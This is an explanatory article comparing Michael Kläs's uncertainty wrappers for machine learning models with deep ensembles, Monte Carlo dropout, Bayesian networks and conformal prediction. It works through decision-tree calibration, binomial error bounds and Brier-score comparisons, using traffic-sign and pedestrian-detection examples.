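# Michael Kläs's uncertainty wrappers compared with mainstream deep learning uncertainty methods

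## 2018: The case for estimating uncertainty outside the model

An uncertainty wrapper is software that surrounds a machine learning model without changing it and gives each output an upper bound on the probability that the output is wrong. Better-known methods of uncertainty quantification, such as Bayesian neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, estimate uncertainty from the predicting model itself. The choice between these approaches matters most where a wrong output can hurt someone, as in a car that brakes or accelerates according to the traffic signs in its camera image.

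Michael Kläs, who developed the wrapper with colleagues, works at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany. The institute lists him as an "Expert for Safe AI". He was also deputy chairman for DIN SPEC 92005, a German standards document on uncertainty in machine learning released in January 2024.

For ordinary software, a developer defines what the program should do, and a reviewer can check the code against that definition. In the short white paper *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, Kläs (2018) pointed out that a learned model has no such complete description. An algorithm generalises the model's behaviour from a sample of data, so engineers can specify the intended behaviour only in part, and people usually find the model's internal structure hard to trace. One example is a neural network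 that recognises traffic signs, which receives a camera image and outputs a sign class such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". Nobody can write a rule that covers every possible image of a stop sign, so the specification amounts to a large collection of labelled photographs, and no test on photographs can guarantee the output for the next one.

If the recogniser gets one test image in 200 wrong, then 0.5% is a fair estimate of its average error rate on similar images, but that figure is the same for a clean sign at noon and a muddy one at dusk. A system that has to decide whether to brake needs the probability that the recogniser's output for the current image is wrong, which is what Kläs means by uncertainty. Nobody can check a single estimate of this probability, because an estimate of 2% is compatible with the output being either right or wrong. One can only compare a whole set of estimates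 with the errors that occurred. The estimates are calibrated if about 2% of the outputs with an estimate of 2% turn out wrong, and overconfident if 10% do.

### What the mainstream methods measure

A plain classifier outputs a score for each sign, and the scores usually add up to one, so they look like probabilities. Kulaga, in *Introduction to Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, warns that developers often rely on these scores without calibrating them and so risk overconfidence. Several methods try to estimate uncertainty more reliably.

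An ordinary neural network has one fixed value for each of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over the weights, which combines a starting assumption (the prior) with the training data. To classify a sign, the program draws T sets of weights, runs the image through the network with each set and averages the results. In slightly shortened form, the formula in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) is p(y | x) ≈ (1/T) Σ p(y | x, Wₜ), where x is the image, y the sign and Wₜ one set of weights. Suppose three draws give "speed limit 30" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.6, and the spread shows that the training data allow conflicting readings of this image. The 0.6 is a degree of belief that depends on the prior and the approximations in the calculation, not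 a count of how often similar outputs were wrong.

Monte Carlo dropout approximates the same thing with less computation. Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training to keep the network from fitting its training examples too closely. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left the random switching on at prediction time and ran the same image through the network many times, with slightly different results. The mean of these results is the prediction, and for a numerical output the uncertainty is their variance plus a term for noise in the data. Much of the method's appeal is that it requires no change to a network that already uses dropout. But according to *Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response* (2024), the estimated uncertainty depends heavily on the dropout rate and the number of dropout layers, and may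 not converge as data is added. Because the designer chooses these settings, two teams with the same photographs could get different uncertainties for the same stop sign.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task. The program averages their outputs and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. With five networks, uncertainty is low when all of them output "stop" and high when they split three to two. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed this as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods. They also argued for training with a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probabilities match the true ones. However, networks with similar training data can make the same mistakes. If the training photographs include no stop signs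 with stickers on them, all five networks may output the same wrong sign, and the measured uncertainty will stay low.

Out-of-distribution detection compares incoming data with the data from development and raises a flag when they differ too much. In SafeML, a method that Fraunhofer IESE has also described, engineers compute statistics of a representative dataset at design time and set thresholds. At runtime, the program computes statistics for the new data and checks them against those thresholds. The result is either a distance or a yes or no. Turning it into an error probability takes further work, because a model can classify an unfamiliar sign correctly if it is legible, yet fail on an ordinary sign that heavy rain has made unreadable.

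Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, distinguish in-model estimates, which come from the predicting model, from outside-model estimates, which come from an independent component. They object that Bayesian networks and deep ensembles need a lot of computation and give no statistical guarantee. They call an estimate dependable if it is an upper bound on uncertainty that holds at a stated confidence level, such as 99%. None of the averages and variances above is such a bound as it stands, but an engineer could get one by collecting fresh labelled images, grouping them by ensemble disagreement and counting the errors in each group. The missing guarantee therefore reflects how people usually use these methods, and doesn't by itself show that the estimate has to come from outside the model.

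### Three sources of uncertainty

Kläs's approach starts by classifying the sources of uncertainty. In 2018 he and A. M. Vollmer divided them into three types, which the white paper shows as the layers of an onion.

Model fit, the core layer, is the error that remains when the recogniser works on good images of the kind its developers had in mind, and an ordinary test measures it. The next layer is input quality (the white paper says "data quality"), the extra error that comes with rain, bad light or poor focus. Kläs defines it as the uncertainty that testers observe in a given situation minus the part that model fit explains. The outer layer is scope compliance, the probability that the current input lies within the target application scope, meaning the conditions for which the developers intended and tested the model. His example of a scope is all valid traffic signs in Germany as passenger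 cars encountered them in 2016. The recogniser is outside this scope on an American road, and the German test results no longer support any claim about its errors there. It can also leave the scope within Germany, because the country introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs in 2017.

Most of the machine learning literature divides uncertainty differently, into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) define aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y | x), the variance that remains in the true outcome Y for a given input x, and count everything else as epistemic. They also show that the boundary depends on the choice of inputs. A die roll is pure chance to an observer who measures nothing, but fully determined for one who could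 measure every physical quantity of the throw. Similarly, if rain smears the image of a speed limit sign so that it fits both 30 and 80, the uncertainty is aleatoric as long as that image is the only input. A second camera with a clear view would resolve it, so the system only lacked information.

Gruber and colleagues fault the literature for largely ignoring data quality and changes between training and deployment. Kläs and Vollmer give roughly these two problems their own layers. The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty helps a developer decide whether to collect more training data, while the onion layers help an engineer decide what to measure in the car. Rain and image quality belong to the middle layer, and position and date to the outer one. But the boundaries between layers can also move. For example, a snow-covered sign is a problem of input quality if the test images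 include winter, but a problem of scope if they were all taken in July.

### The separation argument

In the white paper, Kläs argues for a second estimator because the information that helps a model choose an answer can be quite different from the information that helps it tell likely mistakes from unlikely ones. In his example, low image resolution doesn't help the recogniser choose between "stop" and "give way", but it is good evidence that the choice may be wrong. Kläs adds that many modelling techniques eliminate information that doesn't improve the answers, because keeping it makes the model more sensitive to chance features of its training sample. Once the resolution has been eliminated, an uncertainty estimate from inside the same model can't use it.

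To illustrate the loss, suppose that 10% of images have low resolution, and that the recogniser errs on 20% of those and 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%. Without the resolution or any other information about an image, the best available estimate is 2.9% for every image. That is almost three times the true rate for the sharp images and about a seventh of it for the low-resolution ones, where underestimating the risk is dangerous in a car.

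Kläs credits earlier work for the idea of using a separate model to estimate uncertainty. In *A novel method to estimate model uncertainty using machine learning techniques*, Solomatine and Shrestha (2009) estimated the uncertainty of river flow forecasts. They left the forecasting model, M, as it was and trained a second model, U, on M's past errors. They sorted past days into five overlapping groups with similar conditions, such as low flow or heavy rain with high flow. They then worked out how M's errors varied within each group and trained U to predict the limits of the error for a new day. One version of U predicts the 5% limit and another the 95% limit, and adding each limit to M's forecast gives the ends of a 90% interval. They selected U's inputs separately because the two models are so different. M used rainfall and evaporation, while U used rainfall net of evaporation and the river's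 flow, each for the current and the previous day.

This method has most of the features of Kläs's design, but it came nine years earlier and in another field. The evidence for it comes from only one river catchment in Nepal, with daily records from 1988 to 1995. M was a conventional hydrological model with nine adjustable parameters, not a neural network. The study shows that a separate model with its own inputs can work, but it has no bearing on whether a learned model discards useful information.

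That is the doubtful step in the argument, and the white paper reports no experiment on it. The step is plausible for a model that picks from a list of named variables, where "resolution" might be a column that training ignores. In an image network, resolution instead affects every pixel, and researchers would have to measure, for each network, whether a usable trace of it survives training. Gal and Ghahramani describe dropout as "extracting information from existing models that has been thrown away so far", which implies that the information survives training and is lost only because developers hadn't read it out. They don't show that it includes the kind of information Kläs had in mind.

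There is also reason to expect training to preserve information about resolution, because a proper scoring rule penalises wrong probabilities as well as wrong answers. In the invented recogniser example, with two possible signs and the usual logarithmic penalty, the network is right on 80% of low-resolution images. The average penalty on those images is 0.73 if it states a confidence of 97.1%, and 0.50 if it states 80%, so using resolution reduces the penalty. But a large network can get nearly all its training images right, including the poor ones, and training then does little to lower its confidence on them. Elsewhere in the white paper, Kläs makes the related point that estimates based on development data may be overconfident on new data. This seems a firmer objection to in-model estimates than the one about discarded information, but the remedy is fresh data, which can correct an in-model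 estimate just as well.

The white paper names a second remedy, training one model for both goals. It cites *Multi-Objective Software Effort Estimation* (Sarro, Petrozziello and Harman, 2016), which used an evolutionary algorithm to search for models with both low estimation error and low estimation uncertainty. On 724 software projects from five datasets, the method beat the existing estimators it was compared with. Estimating software effort is very different from recognising traffic signs, but image researchers have had a similar idea. Gruber and colleagues describe a 2017 proposal by Kendall and Gal to include uncertainty in the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, so that noisy inputs with a high predicted uncertainty count for less. Training then directly rewards the network for registering poor image quality. Kläs's premises therefore imply that uncertainty needs its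 own objective and perhaps its own inputs, and a separate component is one way to provide them.

The case for that component is stronger when the network never receives the relevant information. No training method can make a network that takes only camera images use the car's GPS position or a rain sensor reading. Developers could add these as inputs, but they would have to retrain the network, which they can't do with a model bought as a finished product. A poster by Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, illustrates the alternative. The recogniser outputs "speed limit 50" in three cases, with 99.99% as an example of its own confidence. A wrapper that also receives GPS and rain data gives upper bounds on the uncertainty of 100%, 0.2% and 1.7%. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

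An outside estimator also has a weakness, because somebody must think of the relevant conditions in advance. If nobody lists stickers on signs as a factor, the wrapper cannot raise its estimate for a sign with a sticker, whereas the network at least receives the pixels. How much this matters in practice depends on how the wrapper turns its list of conditions into a bound, which Kläs and Sembach (2019) first set out in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-driven Models*.

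## 2019 to 2020: How the wrapper calculates a bound

The wrapper that Kläs and Sembach designed assesses input quality and scope separately, then combines the results. *Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering* (Bandyszak, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2021) explains its parts using the traffic sign recogniser as an example. The quality model converts the rain sensor's signal into a level of precipitation, which is one of several quality factors. The quality impact model, a decision tree, uses these factors to determine how likely the output is to be wrong. The scope model uses the GPS signal to check whether the car is still in Germany, and the scope compliance model turns this and any other scope checks into a probability that the car has left the target application scope. The wrapper requires nothing from the recogniser except its output. In 2020, Kläs and Lisa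 Jöckel, a colleague at IESE, presented a set of tools for building and validating such wrappers.

### Sorting the inputs

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than 5 mm of rain is falling per hour and whether the sign is more than 30 metres away. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, and all inputs in the same leaf get the same estimate. To build the tree, engineers run the recogniser on labelled images and record each image's quality factors and whether the output was right. An algorithm then searches for the questions that best separate the errors from the correct outputs.

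In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues used a common algorithm called CART. For a group of images with error rate p, CART calculates the Gini index, 2p(1 − p), which is zero if the outputs are all right or all wrong. For the invented recogniser that errs on 20% of low-resolution images and 1% of the rest, the index over all images is 0.0563. Splitting the images by resolution lowers the index's weighted average to 0.0498, while splitting them by something irrelevant would leave it unchanged. The algorithm picks the split with the largest drop, then repeats the search within each new group. Groß and colleagues limited the tree to a depth of eight, which allows up to 256 leaves.

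### Why the leaves need fresh data

The error rates that this search produces for the leaves are too extreme to use directly. The algorithm tries many groupings and keeps the ones that look best in the data at hand, and some of them look good only by luck. Suppose the recogniser errs on 5% of images whatever the conditions. A group of 50 images then has a 7.7% chance of containing no errors (0.95^50). If the algorithm compares 40 separate groups of this size, the chance that at least one has no errors is 96%. The tree would then have a leaf with an apparent error rate of zero, although 50 new images from the same conditions would contain 2.5 errors on average.

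The engineers therefore keep the tree's questions but replace its error rates. They run a second dataset, the calibration set, through the tree and count the errors in each leaf again. Because the leaves were fixed before anyone looked at these images, standard statistical methods for counts apply.

Having two datasets also lets engineers choose each one for its purpose. Gerber and colleagues studied a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. They built the tree from 1.2 million data points in which the weather varied evenly, so that rare weather was well represented. They based the weather in the 402,040 calibration points on ten years of observations, because the error rates have to reflect the weather that cars encounter. Groß and colleagues similarly added artificial rain, dirt on the lens and seven other defects to photographs of German traffic signs. They built the tree from images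 with each defect at low, medium and high intensity, and calibrated it with combinations of defects from a pool of 2.7 million realistic situations.

### The bound for one leaf

Suppose that n calibration images end up in a leaf and the recogniser gets all of them right. The observed error rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is u, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − u)ⁿ, which falls as u rises. The upper bound is the value of u at which this chance has dropped to 1 − confidence. Solving for u gives:

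u = 1 − (1 − confidence)^(1/n)

If there are no errors on 1,000 calibration images, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.92% at 99.99% confidence. If the true error rate were higher than that, fewer than one in 10,000 calibration sets of this size would be free of errors. A bound below 0.2% requires 4,601 images without an error.

If the leaf contains k errors, the bound is the value of u at which the chance of k or fewer errors drops to 1 − confidence. Ten errors in 1,000 images, an observed rate of 1%, give a bound of about 2.8% at 99.99% confidence. With 100 errors in 10,000 images, the observed rate is the same, but the bound falls to about 1.4%. More data reduces the safety margin but not the errors themselves. To reduce those, the engineers need a better recogniser or a tree that separates easy images from hard ones more sharply.

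The calculation above is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial probabilities themselves instead of an approximation. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) calculates how much this adds to the interval length and the required sample size. It isn't clear that the wrapper uses this method. Kläs and Sembach cite a survey of binomial intervals by Brown, Cai and DasGupta and an R package called binom, both of which cover several methods. Gerber and colleagues and Groß and colleagues give the confidence level for their calibration but don't name the interval when they describe that step. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), by Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, applies wrappers to small neural networks that identify cell types in blood samples, and it also gives the confidence level without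 naming the interval when it describes the calibration.

The bound depends on the choice of interval. For 1,000 error-free images at 99.99% confidence, the simplest textbook interval (Wald) gives a bound of 0%, which is absurd for this purpose, and the Wilson interval gives 1.36%. Unlike either of these, the exact method reaches at least the stated confidence for every possible error rate, so a safety assessor would want to know which method produced the bound.

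A leaf with few data points gets a high bound even if the model makes no errors in it. Groß and colleagues pruned the tree until every leaf had at least 200 calibration images. With the exact method and their confidence level of 99.9%, the lowest possible bound for a leaf of 200 images is 3.4%. Jöckel and colleagues used a confidence level of 99% and, for three of their four cell types, accepted leaves with as few as 50 data points, where the lowest possible bound is 8.8%. A more detailed tree describes the situation more precisely, but each leaf has fewer data points and therefore a wider margin.

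Rare conditions require large samples for the same reason. If 0.5% of driving takes place in heavy rain, a random sample needs about 920,000 images to put 4,601 of them in the heavy-rain leaf, and one error among those raises the bound to 0.26%. Once the tree is fixed, though, engineers can deliberately collect images in heavy rain, because each leaf has its own count.

### Adding the chance of being out of scope

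All of this applies to inputs within the target application scope. To include the rest, start from the probability that the output is correct:

P(correct) = P(correct | in scope) × P(in scope) + P(correct | outside) × P(outside)

The calibration set provides a lower bound on P(correct | in scope), namely 1 − u_quality. There is no such source for P(correct | outside). "Outside the scope" covers every country, vehicle and kind of sign that the developers didn't plan for, and Kläs and Sembach point out that nobody can obtain a representative sample of that. They assume the worst, that outputs outside the scope are never correct. The last term then disappears. With u_scope for the probability of being outside the scope, the total uncertainty is:

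u = 1 − (1 − u_quality)(1 − u_scope)

With a u_quality of 1.7% and a u_scope of 5%, the result is 1 − 0.983 × 0.95, or about 6.6%. This assumes that the recogniser gets every sign outside its scope wrong, which is pessimistic but keeps the result an upper bound. If it got 60% of those signs right, the error rate would be no more than about 3.6%.

The formula accounts for the three bounds on the poster by Kläs and Jöckel. In case A the GPS coordinates are in New York, so u_scope is 100% and the total is 100% whatever the weather. Cases B and C have the same coordinates in Germany, and the bound rises from 0.2% without rain to 1.7% with 7 mm of rain per hour. The poster's 99.99% is best read as the confidence level that the system requests from the wrapper, rather than the recogniser's own score, because the design includes such a request. On that reading, the exact method requires a leaf with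 at least 4,601 calibration images for case B. Case C could come from 538 error-free images or from a larger leaf with some errors. The 0.2% in case B is ambitious, since the lowest bound that Groß and colleagues reached was 0.72%, even at the lower confidence level of 99.9% and with a wrapper that pooled successive images of the same sign.

The scope half of the formula is much less well supported than the quality half. A GPS check gives a clear yes or no, so u_scope is 0% or 100%. A figure such as 5% needs another source, perhaps a measure of how much the input differs from the development data, and counting errors in the calibration set can't confirm it. The total is an upper bound only if u_scope is one too. Neither Groß and colleagues nor Jöckel and colleagues built a scope compliance model, because all their data came from within the scope.

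### Bounds and the Brier score

The poster also lists how each design step affects the quality of the estimates, using terms from the Brier score. Gerber and colleagues write this score as variance − resolution + unreliability. Variance depends only on the model's overall error rate, and scope checks reduce it by removing inputs on which the model does badly. Resolution is higher the more the leaves' error rates differ from the overall error rate, so sorting the inputs increases it. Calibration reduces unreliability, which is the mismatch between the estimates and the observed error rates.

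The confidence margin works slightly against the last of these, because it makes every estimate higher than the observed rate. For the recogniser with error rates of 20% and 1%, estimates that match these rates exactly give a Brier score of 0.0249, while bounds of 25% and 1.5% give a slightly worse score of 0.0252. The difference is worth accepting to avoid overconfidence, since an estimate that is too low is far more dangerous in a car than one that is too high, but the Brier score penalises both in the same way. Bandyszak and colleagues call the wrapper's estimates unbiased because they don't rely on the model's training data, although in the statistical sense they are deliberately biased upwards.

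### What the guarantee requires

For a bound to hold, the calibration images in a leaf have to be a fair sample of the inputs that later reach it. A wetter year doesn't by itself make the bound invalid, because it only sends more inputs to the rain leaf, but a change in the mix of inputs within the leaf can. Suppose 5% of the calibration images in the rain leaf come from night drives, and the recogniser errs on 10% of those and on 0.5% of the daytime ones. The leaf's error rate is then about 1%, so a bound of 1.7% is correct. But a delivery van that drives only at night has an error rate of 10% in the same leaf, and its wrapper still gives a bound of 1.7%.

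Even in an ordinary car, the 1.7% is a bound on the average error rate in the leaf, not on the error probability of each image. A night image in the rain gets too low an estimate because the tree has no question about darkness. Adding one would fix this example, but images within a leaf will always differ in some ways. The claim that the wrapper gives each output its own estimate therefore needs qualifying, because the estimate is an error bound for the output's group, which may be a poor guide to the individual case.

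The calculation doesn't test whether the calibration set is representative, which is a matter of judgement. Gerber and colleagues used simulated pedestrians, and Groß and colleagues used photographs of traffic signs with artificial rain, so their bounds strictly apply to simulated streets and altered photographs. Extending them to real roads takes a further argument about how realistic the images are, and the 99.9% or 99.99% confidence level doesn't cover the risk that this argument is wrong.

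The images must also be independent of each other. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Espinosa describe the standard problem behind such bounds as estimation from N independent trials. Ten photographs of one sign, taken as the car approaches it, are not ten independent trials, because the recogniser tends to get them right or wrong together.

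Everyone using the bound also has to agree on what counts as an error. Gerber and colleagues accepted a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes around the pedestrian was at least 25% of their combined area. A system that needs the pedestrian's exact position would require a stricter limit and a new calibration. Any update to the model would also require recalibration, because the old counts are of the old model's errors.

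Finally, the confidence level applies to each leaf separately. With 20 leaves at 99% confidence, each bound has up to a 1% chance of being too low. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is too low is at most 20%, so the guaranteed confidence that all 20 hold is only 80%. To get 99% for the whole tree, engineers can raise the level for each leaf to 99.95%. For a leaf with 1,000 error-free images, that raises the bound from 0.46% to 0.76%. The increase is small enough to accept, but a safety case that cites "99% confidence" for a wrapper should state whether the figure applies to one leaf or the whole tree.

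### Reading the tree

Besides the statistical guarantee, Kläs and his colleagues claim that people can check how the wrapper arrives at its estimates. Groß and colleagues write that domain experts can verify the quality impact model because decision trees are transparent. Bandyszak and colleagues expect safety assessments to be easier because analyzing uncertainty no longer depends on the internals of a black box.

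In a pedestrian example from slides by Gerber and colleagues, one path through the tree leads from a visibility value of 0.3 and a distance of 11.450 metres to an uncertainty of 16%. At 11.451 metres, the estimate is 43%. An engineer who knows cameras will object that a millimetre can't matter that much, and can identify the threshold at fault. The group later tried smoother trees because of such jumps. If five networks in a deep ensemble split three to two over a sign, the engineer can see that they disagree but not which condition caused the disagreement.

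An odd threshold doesn't make the bound wrong, however, because calibration counts the errors in whatever groups the tree defines. The expert is most useful for noticing problems that don't show up in the numbers, such as the missing question about darkness or a leaf whose images all come from one city. This addresses the weakest point of the guarantee. Gerber and colleagues judged interpretability by the number of paths a reader has to follow, which is always one for an ordinary tree. That measures the effort of reading the tree, but not whether an expert would spot the missing question.

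A tree's inputs can also be hard to inspect, even if the tree itself is easy to read. Gerber and colleagues allow the quality model to detect rain with a neural network instead of a rain sensor. Calibration accounts for that network's mistakes as long as they are the same on the road as in the calibration data. But an expert who reads "rain: yes" on the path to a leaf can't inspect the network that detected the rain any more easily than the recogniser itself.

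## 2020 to 2023: Tests against deep ensembles, softer trees and conformal prediction

A readable tree with a bound in every leaf is only useful if it separates risky outputs from safe ones. Kläs's group measured this mainly with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and what happened. If uᵢ is the estimated uncertainty of output i, and eᵢ is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, the score over N outputs is:

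Brier score = (1/N) Σ (uᵢ − eᵢ)²

To see where a score comes from, put all outputs with the same estimate into one group. Let p be the overall error rate, and let group k contain a share wₖ of the outputs, with estimate uₖ and observed error rate pₖ. Then:

Brier score = p(1 − p) − Σ wₖ(pₖ − p)² + Σ wₖ(uₖ − pₖ)²

The first term is the variance, the second the resolution and the third the unreliability. The invented recogniser that errs on 20% of low-resolution images and 1% of the rest has a variance of 0.0282. An estimate of 2.9% for every image is perfectly calibrated, so its unreliability is zero, but so is its resolution, and the score stays at 0.0282. Separate estimates of 20% and 1% raise the resolution to 0.0032 and lower the score to 0.0249. The group also reports unspecificity, which is variance minus resolution, and overconfidence, the part of the unreliability that comes from groups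 where uₖ is below pₖ.

In 2020, Kläs and Jöckel applied the score to a wrapper for pedestrian detection. Scope checks, clustering and calibration had the effects listed on their poster, and confidence limits made overconfidence less likely. These results nearly follow from the score's formula. For example, raising every uncertainty estimate can never increase the overconfidence term. The study checked that the wrapper's parts work as intended, but did not compare the wrapper with other methods.

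### Deep ensembles

Jöckel and Kläs compared uncertainty wrappers with deep ensembles in 2021. Ensembles were a demanding baseline because they tend to beat Monte Carlo dropout on both accuracy and uncertainty estimates, according to the survey *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020). Jöckel and Kläs also examined less than ideal conditions, such as limited training data, and Gerber and colleagues report their conclusion that wrappers help especially in those conditions. The advantages Gerber and colleagues list are easier interpretation and statistically sound estimates. These are properties of the method and don't show that the wrapper was better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

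In their summary, Gerber and colleagues don't mention whether the ensemble also had a calibration set and a confidence margin. If it had neither, the methods differed both in where the estimate came from and in whether anyone corrected it with fresh data, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, agree that deep ensembles are not inherently well calibrated, and they correct them with just two numbers. One makes each network's probabilities more or less extreme, and the other increases or reduces the disagreement between networks. JUCAL searches for the pair that gives the lowest logarithmic penalty on labelled calibration data. On text classification tasks, this lowered the penalty by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. Five networks with this correction could outperform 50 with a simpler one. The method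 uses only the networks' outputs, so it works on models that are already trained.

JUCAL improves the ensemble's probabilities but doesn't give an upper bound on the probability of error. Grouping fresh images by the ensemble's uncertainty and counting the errors in each group would provide one, as it does for a wrapper's leaves. In both cases the guarantee comes from the calibration. Kläs could fairly call this extra step a small wrapper because the software sits outside the ensemble, but it would use only the model's own uncertainty estimate, which he warns against relying on in his argument for separation.

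The group gives a better reply in its blood cell study, where Jöckel and colleagues acknowledge that developers can recalibrate a model's scores afterwards, but object that this still leaves out relevant information from beyond the model's input, such as a rain sensor's reading. This is a good reason to use the rain sensor, but developers could use the ensemble too, by making disagreement between its networks another quality factor. The tree might then split first on whether at least four of five networks agree, and then on whether it is raining. Calibration would account for any flaws in the disagreement measure, as it does for a poor rain detector.

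The group has already used a single network's outputs as factors in the tree. When Jöckel and colleagues added the network's own output, the Brier score for one cell type fell from 0.00311 to 0.00286. The time-series wrapper by Groß and colleagues takes a majority vote over successive images of a traffic sign and gives the tree factors such as the share of outputs that agree with the vote. On the same voted outputs, these factors improved the Brier score from 0.0498 to 0.0356. The gain suggests that a model's outputs contain useful evidence about its errors, although agreement over time differs from agreement between networks. Adding an ensemble would require the computation for several networks, and a customer who has bought a single finished model may not be able to get the others.

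Kläs's group doesn't appear to have published a benchmark against Bayesian neural networks or Monte Carlo dropout. *DIN SPEC 92005*, Fraunhofer IESE's article about the standards document, lists selected publications from 2018 to 2023, and none of their titles mentions such a benchmark. If the wrappers beat ensembles, they would probably beat dropout too, given the survey's ranking, but this is an inference.

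### Softer trees

The next study compared the wrapper's tree with alternatives that could replace it within the wrapper. Gerber and colleagues wanted to remove the jumps in the tree's estimates, such as the one from 16% to 43% over a millimetre of distance. They recorded pedestrians crossing the road at distances of up to 25 metres in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used a pretrained YOLOv3 detector without optimising it, and it failed in about 28% of cases. They calibrated each method on about 400,000 cases at 99.99% confidence and evaluated it on about 400,000 others. No recorded sequence appeared in both sets.

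A random forest averages the estimates of many trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. A fuzzy tree lets an input belong to several leaves at once. In Gerber and colleagues' example, a pedestrian 8.76 metres away belongs half to one branch and half to the next, and the second half divides equally again. The estimate is 0.5 × 38% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.25 × 24%, or about 27%. The weights shift gradually with distance, and so does the estimate. A soft tree does much the same with a smooth curve at each question. In the study, ensembles of fuzzy and soft trees scored slightly worse than the single trees.

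| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.12176 | 0.12109 | 0.00066 | 0.00000074 |
| Random forest | 0.11908 | 0.00646 | 0.11261 | 0.05918 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.13568 | 0.01252 | 0.12316 | 0.07617 |
| Soft tree | 0.16239 | 0.00001 | 0.16238 | 0.10664 |

The random forest had the best Brier score, about 2% lower than the ordinary tree's, but Gerber and colleagues consider forests less attractive in many cases because their unreliability and overconfidence are much worse. The overconfidence figures differ by a factor of about 80,000, but they are not comparable, so the difference doesn't settle which model a safety engineer should prefer.

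The total Brier score doesn't depend on how the estimates are grouped, but its components do. An ordinary tree has a limited number of leaves, so thousands of cases share each estimate and the observed error rate in a group is informative. A forest averages many trees and can produce a slightly different estimate for almost every case. A group then contains a single case, so its observed error rate is either 0% or 100%.

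Suppose 100 detections each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and 20 of them are. If all the estimates are exactly 20%, there is one group, and both unreliability and overconfidence are zero. If the estimates instead differ in the fifth decimal place, which makes no practical difference, every detection becomes its own group. Each of the 20 wrong detections then counts as an underestimate of 80 percentage points, and the overconfidence becomes 20 × 0.8² / 100 = 0.128. The unreliability rises to 0.16, which is the whole Brier score, and the unspecificity drops to zero.

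The soft tree's row looks like this too, with an unspecificity of 0.00001 and an unreliability that makes up practically the whole score. The forest's row is close to it. Gerber and colleagues don't describe binning similar estimates together, so a large part of the reported gap may come from how the estimates were grouped. A fairer test would sort each method's estimates into, say, ten equally large bins and compare the error rates there. Groß and colleagues later applied the same idea by drawing their calibration plots in 10% steps. Until someone does this for the forest, its overconfidence is unknown, and the only safe comparison is the total score, where the forest is slightly ahead.

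A forest also averages bounds on different groups, which doesn't give a bound on the cases those groups have in common. Suppose one tree puts a pedestrian in a rain leaf with a bound of 10%, and another puts the same pedestrian in a long-distance leaf, also with a bound of 10%. The average is 10%, but both bounds can be correct even if the error rate for distant pedestrians in the rain is 30%. Engineers could fix this by calibrating the forest's final estimates in fixed groups, but the estimates would then jump at the edges of those groups. Bounds that come from counting seem to require some loss of smoothness.

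### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a stronger competitor to uncertainty wrappers than deep ensembles are because, like the wrappers, it provides a statistical guarantee and works with any model. It uses held-out data to turn a single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage.

A simple version of conformal prediction for traffic signs needs 99 calibration images. For each one, the program records the score the network gave to the true sign, and the lowest of these 99 scores becomes the threshold. For a new image, the program outputs the set of all signs that score at least as high as the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its true sign is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 1% chance of being the lowest, so the set contains the true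 sign with 99% probability. A clear image of a speed limit sign might give the set {30}, and a rain-smeared one {30, 80}, in which case the car can drive at 30 because that satisfies both limits.

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, compared the two methods with each other and with an in-model baseline. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates for single predictions. Jöckel and colleagues note that conformal prediction was not designed for that task, so the result mostly confirms that each tool suits its purpose. For prediction sets, combining the two methods worked best. The combination did better than the others on adaptivity (harder inputs get larger sets) and on conditional coverage (the promised coverage also holds within particular kinds of input, not just overall). This suggests that the wrapper's quality factors are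 useful outside the wrapper.

The two guarantees also differ because the 99% in the example is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. They have only one, and its threshold may be too high. The true coverage falls below some value c only if all 99 calibration scores lie in the top share c of scores, which has a probability of c⁹⁹. For c = 99%, this is 37%, so more than a third of such calibration sets give a predictor that misses its target. About one in seven gives a coverage below 98%.

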